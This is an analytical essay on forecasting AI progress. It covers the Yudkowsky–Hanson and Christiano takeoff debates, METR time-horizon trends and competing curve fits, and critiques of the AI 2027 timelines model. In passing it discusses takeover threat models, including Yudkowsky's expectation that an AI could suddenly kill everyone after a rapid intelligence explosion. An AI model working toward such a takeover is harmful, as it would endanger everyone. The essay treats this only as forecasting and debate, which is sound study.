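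The gaps are clearest in his estimate of what would start a takeoff. His median estimate was an AI well beyond a program that improves other programs, but significantly short of many sped-up copies of John von Neumann. He says he based this mostly on ignorance. He gives any particular advance in AI much less than a 50% chance of starting an explosion, and a much higher chance that some advance will do so "in the next N decades". He doesn't give a value for N.

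### Christiano's challenge

Paul Christiano published the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in 2018. He argued that very powerful AI will transform the economy before incredibly powerful AI arrives. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the current rate.

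Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed this essay in September 2021. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He saw no reason why an AI with 95% of the necessary technology should have even 10% of the impact. Chimpanzees have most of what goes into a human brain, but they can't travel a tenth of the way to the Moon. Regulation could also keep partly capable AI from affecting the economy much. For instance, designing vaccines faster achieves little if approval takes most of the time.

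Christiano's essay had already answered the point about chimpanzees by arguing that evolution did not select them for usefulness, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance and contrasted it with his 2013 analysis, which had tried to infer from history how much a given investment in intelligence returns. That was a reasonable standard, but his own analysis had not met it either.

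The disagreement was hard to test. Until the takeoff began, Yudkowsky expected the same economic growth as someone who expected no takeoff at all, so ordinary growth in 2022 or 2026 could not count in his favour. Christiano wanted to find nearer-term questions on which they disagreed, but they found few. The best known was whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

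AI did reach that level, and Yudkowsky had given this outcome at least twice the probability that his opponent had. Someone who had thought the two equally reliable on such questions should now favour Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1. The result is evidence that AI can improve faster than a careful advocate of gradual progress expects, but it has little bearing on whether one AI can far surpass the rest of the world.

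### How the forecast has fared

| Question | Yudkowsky in 2008 | Hanson in 2008 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to capable AI | Programs based on insight into intelligence | Probably copies of human brains | Neural networks trained on huge datasets |
| Sharing between AI systems | Rare and difficult | Common | Common |
| Leading projects | One far ahead after takeoff | Close together | Close together, before any takeoff |
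| Speed of takeoff | Weeks or hours, perhaps two years | A few years | Not yet known |

Neither man foresaw how developers would build capable AI. Yudkowsky was right that a system able to do demanding intellectual work would have to be general enough to learn many different jobs. But he was wrong to think that little of what one AI learned would be reused in another, which was one of his main reasons for expecting a local takeoff. He observed in 2008 that programmers could get raw data for a new AI but not content that another AI had already learned. Programmers now routinely download trained models and adapt them.

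The debate is best scored against a short list of outcomes that Yudkowsky said should or should not happen. He allowed that researchers, not the AI itself, might push a system fairly smoothly up to average human ability. He thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree, and it is roughly what happened. He ruled out researchers continuing to push such a system smoothly past the level of a very intelligent human without an explosion. AI is already past that level in some fields but still fails at some debugging that experienced researchers can do. If it overtakes the best researchers at AI research and progress stays smooth for years afterwards, Yudkowsky's forecast will have failed by his own standard.

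In a conversation also held in September 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo agreed that deep learning had produced powerful AI without recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky regretted focusing on the most interesting way Hanson could be wrong and missing a more boring one, that developers could simply use far more computing power. But he thought his original argument had not been falsified, because he had always meant that self-improvement would carry AI far beyond the human level, not up to it.

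The 2008 posts only partly support that. In the scenario Yudkowsky then called the major nightmare, an AI less intelligent than its programmers improves itself to the level of a very intelligent human and then beyond. Yudkowsky accepted Ngo's more general criticism that the argument had relied on an unstated premise that nothing else would make self-improvement less important.

A harsher online retrospective, *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, finds that gradual acceleration describes AI's history better than an intelligence explosion does. New abilities have sometimes appeared suddenly, but no such jump has set off a chain of others. That is a fair summary of the period before AI began doing much AI research, but Yudkowsky's argument applies least to that period. The retrospective also argues that the energy cost of computing rules out a fast takeoff.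 Commenters objected that present computers are far from the physical limits, and one questioned whether taking a week instead of a day would make an explosion a mere "gust of warm wind".

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* takes Yudkowsky's claim to be that an AI would jump from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours. Refuting that version does not refute a two-year takeoff, but anyone who retreats to two years can no longer argue that nobody would have time to react. Hanson pointed out in 2008 that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it.

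### When to trust a model one cannot see

Hanson eventually asked what Yudkowsky knew that other people didn't, and why he couldn't tell them. An outsider might reason that such a confident expert must have good grounds, even if he can't explain them. Yudkowsky described when that inference works. If a reliable program reports an 80% chance that a fair coin landed heads, a listener can infer that the program received evidence favouring heads by 4 to 1, because it would not report 80% otherwise.

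People are less reliable than that program. Let H be the claim that a sudden takeoff is coming, and C the fact that an expert is very confident of it. Bayes' rule gives

P(H | C) = P(C | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(C | H) × P(H) + P(C | not H) × P(not H)]

Suppose a listener starts with a credence of 10%.

| Chance of such confidence if H is true | Chance of such confidence if H is false | Listener's new credence |
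|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 60% | 14% |
| 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% |

In the top row, the expert would be equally confident whether he was right or wrong, so his confidence is no evidence that he is right, however expert he is. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the first two columns. To move Hanson from 1% to 10%, Yudkowsky's confidence would have had to be 11 times as likely if he was right as if he was wrong.

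A record of risky predictions is the best evidence about that ratio. Suppose a forecaster gave 60% to each of three unrelated events that others put at 20%, and all three happened. The results would favour the forecaster's judgement over theirs by 27 to 1. Predictions that everyone shared would not favour anyone, and misses have to count as well as hits. Yudkowsky's record includes his Olympiad prediction, but also his prediction that sharing between AI systems would be difficult and his abandoned date of 2021 for the singularity.

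Agreement among experts is also stronger evidence if they reached their views separately. If two experts' views each deserve a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1, together they raise a credence of 10% to 50%. If one expert merely learned the view from the other, they raise it only to 25%. Yudkowsky applied this distinction in 2008, when he declined to cite the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman as support for one of his own ideas. He believed Cheeseman had thought of it first, but the two had since talked, and Yudkowsky had influenced some of Cheeseman's opinions.

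Incentives affect how likely someone is to sound confident when wrong. Yudkowsky worked for an institute that raised money to prevent the disaster he forecast, and Hanson was an economist defending the methods of economics. These incentives don't show that either man was wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest, such as Yudkowsky's admission that he had not foreseen what computing power alone would achieve.

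Someone who claims to have a secret model also needs a reason for keeping it secret. If people with good models publish them 80% of the time, and people without one never do, silence is five times as likely from someone with no model. A good reason for silence removes most of the suspicion that there is no model, but it is not evidence that the model exists or is any good. Yudkowsky told Ngo that anyone who really knew which breakthrough might lead to human-level AI should tell only a few carefully chosen people. That is a sensible reason for hiding the breakthrough, but a weaker one for hiding a probability. He also said that he probably would not publish his number for the chance of an unexpected rescue from disaster, if he had one. Someone with a dangerous secret could still publish predictions that follow from it, or show the model to a sceptic whom both sides trust.

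In 2008, however, Yudkowsky explained his reasons at great length and said that nobody could calculate the missing numbers. So there was no hidden model to defer to, only the judgement of someone who had thought about the subject for years and whose record is mixed. If we give that judgement a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1, it should raise a credence from 20% to 33%, and Hanson's from 1% to about 2%.

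## Is the growth in AI task length exponential or about to flatten?

When Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in 2008, they had no agreed measure of AI's ability. METR's time horizon now provides one for software work, and it has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. METR put the doubling time at about 7 months in March 2025, 4.3 months in January 2026 and 3.6 months in November 2026. In February 2026 three researchers argued that the data could plausibly fit a curve that levels off instead. The next models scored well above their curve, but no fit to early data can rule out a plateau at a higher level.

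### How METR measures a time horizon

METR tests AI models on tasks from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The formula, which Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, write in a slightly different form, is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which p is 50%. The constant β describes how sharply p falls as t increases.

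If β is 1, the odds of success are h divided by t. A model with a one-hour horizon then has odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, on a 15-minute task, and odds of 1 to 4, or 20%, on a four-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives horizons for 80% success, and this model's would be 15 minutes. A one-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can be trusted with an hour's work, since it would fail about half of one-hour tasks.

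### Three headline figures

METR's first study used 170 tasks and models released since 2019. The models' horizons lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as expected if growth is exponential. The best model of early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. METR predicted that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month.

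For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR increased the number of tasks to 228 and retested 14 of the models. The doubling time now depended heavily on which models and tasks METR counted.

| Models released since | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top figure on the right uses the original scores for models from before 2023. The 4.3-month figure is the 131 days in the middle row. Nearly half of the drop from 196 days comes from leaving out the older models, and most of the rest comes from changing the tasks.

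In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. They found horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Progress sped up around 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The fall in headline estimates from 7 months to 4.3 and then 3.6 doesn't show that progress has kept speeding up since, because METR's January estimate for models since 2024 was already shorter than the November figure.

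### Few long tasks and wide error bars

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's revised set take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. On the revised set, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

The next version, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours (interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test was nearly saturated. Of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, AI had completed 14 at least some of the time. When a model can do almost everything in a test, the results give little information about the task length at which it would start to fail.

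METR's estimates of the growth rate are more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and including the failed ones raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't affect how long they take to double.

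ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias that would change the slope. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them faster than ordinary people would. If so, METR's horizons for recent models are too low, and true growth is faster than its figure.

Equal increases in task length may not reflect equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's time horizon can rise quickly to 30 minutes without much gain in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes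 the broader objection that most test scores only rank AI systems, so they cannot show whether progress is accelerating or stalling. Time horizons do have a natural unit, but it measures human effort, so exponential growth in task length may not mean exponential growth in the underlying ability.

### A sigmoid fitted to minutes

Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to METR's original scores for 15 leading models, the latest being OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. A sigmoid's inflection point is where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow. In the best fit, it fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out.

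A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The fit placed that point between the releases of OpenAI's o3 in April, which METR scored at 94 minutes, and GPT-5 in August, which METR scored at 138 minutes. So the fit implied a ceiling of roughly three to four and a half hours.

Ge and colleagues got this result by fitting the horizons in minutes, whereas METR fits their logarithms. A sigmoid with the same inflection date, a ceiling of 220 minutes and an early doubling time of 87 days comes close to Ge and colleagues' curve. It predicts 174 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose measured horizon is 173 minutes. But it predicts only about 20 seconds for GPT-4, from March 2023, which METR had measured at 5.4 minutes. That error of about five minutes hardly affects a fit in minutes, but on a logarithmic scale it is an error by a factor of 16, which would ruin the fit.

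Fitting the logarithms of the scores is better here because METR's uncertainty grows in proportion to the score. The interval was 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so each spans a factor of four or five. In a fit to the raw minutes, a five-minute error counts equally for both models, so the few highest scores determine the shape of the curve.

The sigmoid's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, since METR did not choose its curve to minimise errors in minutes. They also tested the sigmoid only on the data they had used to fit it.

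### Two technologies, each with its own ceiling

Ge and colleagues also proposed a cause for the slowdown. They think that AI's ability is the product of two technologies: the base model, which learns from huge amounts of text, and reasoning, which developers add by training the model to work through problems step by step. Their equation is

h = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R)

B stands for base ability and R for reasoning ability, which is zero for models without reasoning. Each follows its own sigmoid, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants fitted to the data. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. On this account, base models were then approaching their limits, and reasoning kept the total growing.

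This time the researchers fitted the model to success on individual tasks, using a formula that contains the logarithm of the horizon. They estimated that base ability had passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. The model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

This forecast is better than the simple sigmoid because it includes a reason for the bend. But it has more adjustable constants, and the researchers had no unused data to test it on. They offered it as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast, and thought continued exponential growth was plausible too.

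A theorem in the paper shows how a series of sigmoids can look exponential. Suppose ability is the product of four technologies that grow at the same rate at first and level off one after another. Ability grows at four times the rate of each technology, then three times, and so on until it stops. Growth would look fairly smooth, but the doubling time would get longer at every stage. METR's doubling time got shorter after 2024. The four equal technologies cannot explain this, but the two-part model can accommodate it because it lets reasoning grow faster than base ability.

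### What the next models scored

The blogger akimakimov reports in *AGI Progress Journal* that METR scored OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 394 minutes and Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, the latter somewhat above Cotra's figure of 12 hours. The table compares measured horizons with the approximate sigmoid described above.

| Model | Release | Sigmoid | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.9 hours | 2.9 hours |
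| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.9 hours | 4.8 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 3.0 hours | 6.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.2 hours | about 12 hours |

METR had scored Opus 4.5 at 4.8 hours on the original tasks before the paper appeared, but Ge and colleagues did not include that score. It would not have refuted the sigmoid on its own, because its interval went down to 1.8 hours. The score for Opus 4.6 does refute the sigmoid, because even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is above the implied ceiling. The revised tasks explain only a little of this higher score, since they raised the score of Opus 4.5 by 11% and that of GPT-5 by 55%.

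The original exponential forecast was also too low. With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon should have grown by less than a third between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but it more than doubled. The two-part model didn't predict this jump either, because its forecast for early 2026 was about the same as METR's.

In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% range from 15 to 40. By March she thought this was much too conservative. The best score in METR's November report was 27 hours, close to her original median, but it was measured on different tasks from February's 12 hours. METR's comparison of models on the same tasks gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. Calculating the doubling time from the February and November scores instead gives almost eight months, which could be mistaken for growth slowing by half.

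The two-part model's forecast of a plateau is still unresolved but should be settled soon. At the predicted inflection point in June 2026, reasoning would be at half its ceiling and base ability would be past half of its ceiling. The horizon could then grow less than fourfold across all later models. If it kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow fourfold in about seven months and exceed that limit by January 2027.

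Ge and colleagues add that a breakthrough as important as reasoning could restart growth. That is reasonable, but unless someone says beforehand what counts as a breakthrough, the forecast is hard to refute, because a supporter could explain any further growth by adding another sigmoid.

### Why early data leave the ceiling open

The failure of a low ceiling tells us little about higher ones. A sigmoid has the formula

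h = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, t₀ the date of the inflection point and r the early growth rate. Well before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is far larger than 1, so the 1 makes almost no difference. Dropping it gives

h ≈ K·e^(−r·t₀) × e^(rt)

Well before its inflection point, a logistic curve with ceiling K, growth rate r and inflection time t₀ is nearly exponential. Data from that period can determine r and the product K·e^(−r·t₀), but not K and t₀ separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later gives nearly the same early curve.

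When the sigmoid has reached 20% of its ceiling, it is 20% below the exponential, and its growth rate has also fallen by 20%. These three percentages are equal at every point on the curve. The next table shows how this lengthens a doubling time that started at 3.6 months.

| Share of ceiling reached | Position on the curve | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 22 months before the inflection point | 3.7 months |
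| 6% | 14 months before | 3.8 months |
| 20% | 7 months before | 4.5 months |
| 50% | at the inflection point | 7.2 months |
| 80% | 7 months after | 18 months |

If the ceiling is 135 hours, a little over three working weeks, then a horizon of 27 hours is 20% of it, so the doubling time would have lengthened from 3.6 months to 4.5. METR's change of tasks in January 2026 shifted the doubling time by about as much. Time-horizon data therefore can't exclude a plateau at 135 hours, even though it would be less than a year away.

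METR's measurements count against a plateau close to the present level. If AI had already reached half its ceiling, the doubling time should be twice what it was, and METR has found no such slowdown. If an objector thinks the curve has already bent, and not just that it will bend someday, the data can test that claim.

By the same formula, a ceiling a thousand times higher takes ten more doublings to reach, which is only three years at the current pace. So a forecaster with a rough estimate of the ceiling could give a fairly precise date for the bend, but that estimate has to come from knowledge of what drives progress.

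*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes the faster growth in AI task length since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Developers could expand this training very quickly while it used a small part of their computing power, but once it uses a large part, it can grow only as fast as their total computing power. The post therefore predicts that in 2026 or 2027 growth will fall from tenfold a year back to a slower pace. Before 2024, task length grew about threefold a year.

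Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure shows no sign of the slowdown yet. If the slowdown comes in 2027, task length will still keep growing. At threefold a year, a 27-hour horizon would reach a working month in under two years.

### How long an unexplained trend should last

Scott Alexander answered Ge and colleagues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He agrees that every exponential eventually levels off, but objects to assuming that it will do so just when somebody analyses it. United Nations forecasters have repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, but the rates kept falling. Energy forecasters year after year made the same mistake about the growth of solar power.

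Alexander picked these examples because the forecasters were wrong, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. Other trends did slow. The airspeed record, which he also discusses, rose through a succession of engine types and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. World population also stopped following its hyperbolic curve.

Alexander thinks it is best to understand the process behind a trend. For people who don't understand it, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a trend of unknown cause will probably last about as long as it already has. He dates the current period of AI progress from 2019 and calculates a 22% chance that it will end within another two years.

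The calculation assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. Let f be the fraction of its life that has passed, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the trend has lasted 7 years, its total life is 7/f. It ends within two more years if 7/f is less than 9, or f is greater than 7/9. The probability of that is 1 − 7/9 = 2/9, about 22%. Laplace's rule of succession, applied to the same seven years, gives 20%.

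Alexander writes that the trend should continue for seven more years "on average", but seven years is the median. There is an even chance that the trend is more than half over, in which case less than seven years remain. The mean is infinite, because the rule assigns so much probability to the trend lasting a very long time. It implies a 10% chance that the trend will last another 63 years. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, that would multiply the horizon by more than 10³², and the tasks would take a person far longer than the age of the universe. So the rule is unreliable over long periods, whatever its merits for the next two years.

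The answer also depends on when the trend began, which the rule cannot be used to determine. If it began in 2017, the date Alexander gives for OpenAI's first GPT model, the chance of it ending within two years is 18%. If we count only the faster growth that began around 2024, the trend has lasted barely three years, and the chance is 40%.

The rule's assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. METR began measuring time horizons because AI had become impressive, and people argue about the curve because it is steep. If trends attract the most attention near their end, the rule overestimates how much longer they will last. Alexander also notes that forecasters who have studied the inputs think AI can keep scaling at its current rate for another few years. Anyone who accepts their view has a better basis for an estimate than the rule, and that estimate is probably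 shorter than seven years.

If Lindy's law gives a 78% chance that the present pace will last two more years, the remaining 22% covers every way the trend could end in that time, including both a plateau and an intelligence explosion, in which horizons would start doubling much faster. The rule is a reply to people who confidently expect a plateau, but it counts equally against people who confidently expect an explosion by 2028.

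### Measured errors of technology forecasts

Another way to judge a trend is to check how well similar extrapolations have done. *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) did this with historical cost data for 53 technologies. It forecast each technology's costs using only data from before a given date, then compared the forecasts with what happened.

They treated progress as an exponential trend with random shocks that accumulate from year to year. In its simplest form, their model gives a typical error, on a logarithmic scale, of

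s × √(τ + τ²/m)

where s is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from having misjudged the growth rate. After the researchers allowed for shocks that persist into the following year, the errors of very different technologies fitted one common distribution.

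Greenblatt's doubling times for 2024 and 2025 suggest yearly shocks of perhaps 0.4 for AI's time horizon. With seven years of data, the typical error would then be a factor of about 1.9 after two years and 4.5 after seven. METR's first curve gives one chance to check. Extended from early 2025, it put the horizon at eight or nine hours in November 2026, about a third of the 27 hours that METR found. That is a miss of about twice the typical size, and it was too low. (The change of tasks makes the comparison approximate.)

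On Farmer and Lafond's model, growth is extremely unlikely to stop completely within two years. The seven-month trend implies thirteenfold growth over that time, so if growth stopped, the forecast error would be four times the typical size. Such a stop is much more plausible under Lindy's law. The results differ because Farmer and Lafond's equation has no upper limit, and its growth rate can vary but doesn't tend to fall to zero.

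Their results are still the best reason to take an exponential forecast seriously for the next few years, though they support one less strongly for AI than for solar panels. Their data are mostly about costs, and people tend to keep long records of technologies that kept improving. Few of those technologies improved anywhere near tenfold a year, and those that improved faster tended to do so more erratically.

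### Work without a checkable answer

METR's curve could keep rising while AI improves much more slowly at other work. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

METR added some tasks that call for judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached a borderline rating for its test designs, while every model from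 a year earlier was clearly below the standard. METR has too few such tasks to fit a curve.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's curve with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. He calculates horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google for 80% success on the work that employees gave to AI. Estimates for the same models based on METR's curve were 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the curve predicts.

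This is good evidence that the horizon on METR's tasks overstates what AI can reliably do in an office. Some of the gap may come from the comparison itself, because Naam inferred the longer horizons from other test scores, and employees may give AI tasks that nobody could complete as described. If the gap stays at a factor of 33, real work would lag by five doublings, or 18 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months. A gap that keeps widening would be more serious, because it would mean that the horizon on real work takes longer to double. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish that.

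### A continuing curve and an explosion

If the horizon keeps growing tenfold a year, it will go from 27 hours to 2,700 in two years, which is more than a year of full-time work. That would make it much more likely that AI could take over AI research, at least where results are easy to check. But AI would be improving no faster than it does now, so this would not be an intelligence explosion. Fitting ten years of progress at the present pace into one year would require the doubling time to fall from 110 days to 11.

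In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra's forecast of superintelligence within a year depends on acceleration that compounds, with each improvement shortening the wait for the next. If AI doubled the pace of research only once, the doubling time would drop from 3.6 months to 1.8 and stay there, so the curve would be steeper but still exponential.

The speed-up around 2024 is poor evidence that AI progress is compounding. AI was still writing very little of Anthropic's code at the start of 2025, so it can't have been doing much of the research that made progress faster in 2024. Reinforcement learning is a more likely cause. A forecast that assumed continuing acceleration has also done badly. In early 2026 akimakimov fitted a curve with a shrinking doubling time and expected a horizon of more than 60 hours by July. METR's best score in November was less than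 half that, though on harder tasks.

Wide error bars make acceleration, like a plateau, hard to detect early. Suppose that from now on each doubling of the time horizon takes 20% less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months. By this formula, the horizon would become infinite after 18 months. After a year it would have doubled about five times, compared with just over three at a steady pace, so it would be about three times as long as the steady curve predicts. That gap is smaller than the error bars for Opus 4.6 alone, which spanned a factor of 12.

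## AI 2027 and biological anchors: published forecasting models under outside checks

METR's curve shows the length of tasks AI can complete, but not the length it would have to reach before it could take over AI research. The forecasting model behind *AI 2027*, which Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic published with its code in April 2025, estimates that length. Outsiders soon found a programming error in the model, a graph that did not match the model, and an assumption about growth that largely determines its dates. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report was the best-known earlier model of this kind, and reviewers have had longer to check it.

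### Two methods for one date

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. A company with such a system could use 5% of its computing power to run thirty AI agents for each of its research engineers. Each agent would finish coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in 2027 and the intelligence explosion follows.

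Their first method, time-horizon extension, continues METR's trend. It starts from the 15-minute tasks that the best public model of March 2025 could complete 80% of the time, and doubles that length every 4.5 months. This rate is a compromise between METR's figures of 7 months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years of human work, while Jurkovic thought it would need six weeks. The model then adds about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models than they release. The 15-minute starting point is fixed, but most of the other figures are the middle of a range. The program draws values from these ranges thousands of times to produce a spread of dates.

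The second method, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which AI and human experts compete under a time limit. Forecasters estimate when AI will match the best human on these tasks, then how many more months it will need to handle real work. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a third set of estimates. The table gives the middle estimates in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

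| What AI still has to master | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several linked projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised skills | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and low cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The columns add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months. The model shortens these totals because AI speeds up research along the way. The first method gave both Lifland and Jurkovic a median of 2027. The second gave medians of 2028 with Lifland's estimates, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's.

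Some of these entries rest on very little evidence. Lifland's estimate for work without outside feedback is the product of three guesses: 1 to 18 months, a factor of 2 to 10, and a fraction of 10% to 50%. He asked an AI model to multiply them, got roughly 0.8 to 45 months, and kept that range because it seemed about right. If the three guesses are independent and have the same kind of distribution as the rest of the model, the product is nearer 0.7 to 27 months, with a middle value of 4 instead of 6. The two-month difference hardly matters in a forecast this uncertain, but the decimal places in the table suggest far more knowledge than the forecasters had.

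### A curve that passes every threshold by the end of 2028

Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. They called this growth "superexponential". It is hyperbolic growth in the sense used for Solomonoff's example, because the waiting times have a finite sum:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

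With March 2025 as the starting point, the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. The first n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which gives the dates in the third column below. The other columns use the forecasters' two alternatives, in which the doubling time either stays constant or grows by 10% with each doubling. None of the dates account for the later adjustments or any help AI gives to research.

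| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Each 10% faster | Constant | Each 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks (Jurkovic) | 10 | August 2027 | December 2028 | early 2031 |
| Ten years (Lifland) | 16 | April 2028 | April 2031 | early 2039 |
| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's range) | 23 | August 2028 | November 2033 | 2055 |

Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder is 80 times Jurkovic's. With a constant doubling time, this puts their dates more than two years apart, but on the accelerating curve the difference is under eight months. Choosing the accelerating curve therefore brings the date forward and also makes the forecasters' disagreement about the threshold look unimportant.

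In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique centred on this assumption. On the accelerating curve, changing the starting point or the threshold cannot move the date past 2028. Another reader tested this by changing the starting horizon in the published code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely arrival date was still in 2026.

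Lifland answered that anyone who starts the model at a much shorter horizon should also lower the chance of acceleration, because the arguments for acceleration are stronger for long tasks. That is a fair reply to the nanosecond test, but the original code did not link the two numbers. Lifland added a link in May 2025 by letting the chance of acceleration rise with the horizon.

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, makes a fuller case for the curve in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* than it did in the original. By METR's definition, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. If AI can reach that level with a finite amount of progress, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The group also argues that a 1,000-year task requires nearly the same skills as a 2,000-year task, so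 late doublings should be easier than early ones. Its members now think they should have given accelerating growth a probability above 45%.

Both arguments make it plausible that the curve steepens eventually, but neither shows that the steepening had begun in March 2025, or that each doubling should be 10% faster rather than 3% or 20%. Counting from March 2025, the curve would reach infinity in 150 months, in 2037, at 3%, and in less than two years, in early 2027, at 20%. The original model used a fixed 10%, and Lifland gave it a range in the May revision.

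### What the code did, and what the graph showed

The model has a second source of acceleration, whichever curve the program uses. AI helps researchers, so progress speeds up as the superhuman coder gets closer. Lifland estimated that AI would multiply the pace of algorithmic research by 8.5 once such a coder existed. Suppose the multiplier starts at 1.1. The forecasters meant the excess over 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point. The code instead made the whole multiplier grow exponentially, which gives 3.06.

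Titotal exposed this error by running the model backwards. If the whole multiplier grows exponentially, it was below 1 a few years ago, which would mean AI tools were slowing research down. The intended formula never falls below 1. Correcting the error moved the median by about nine months.

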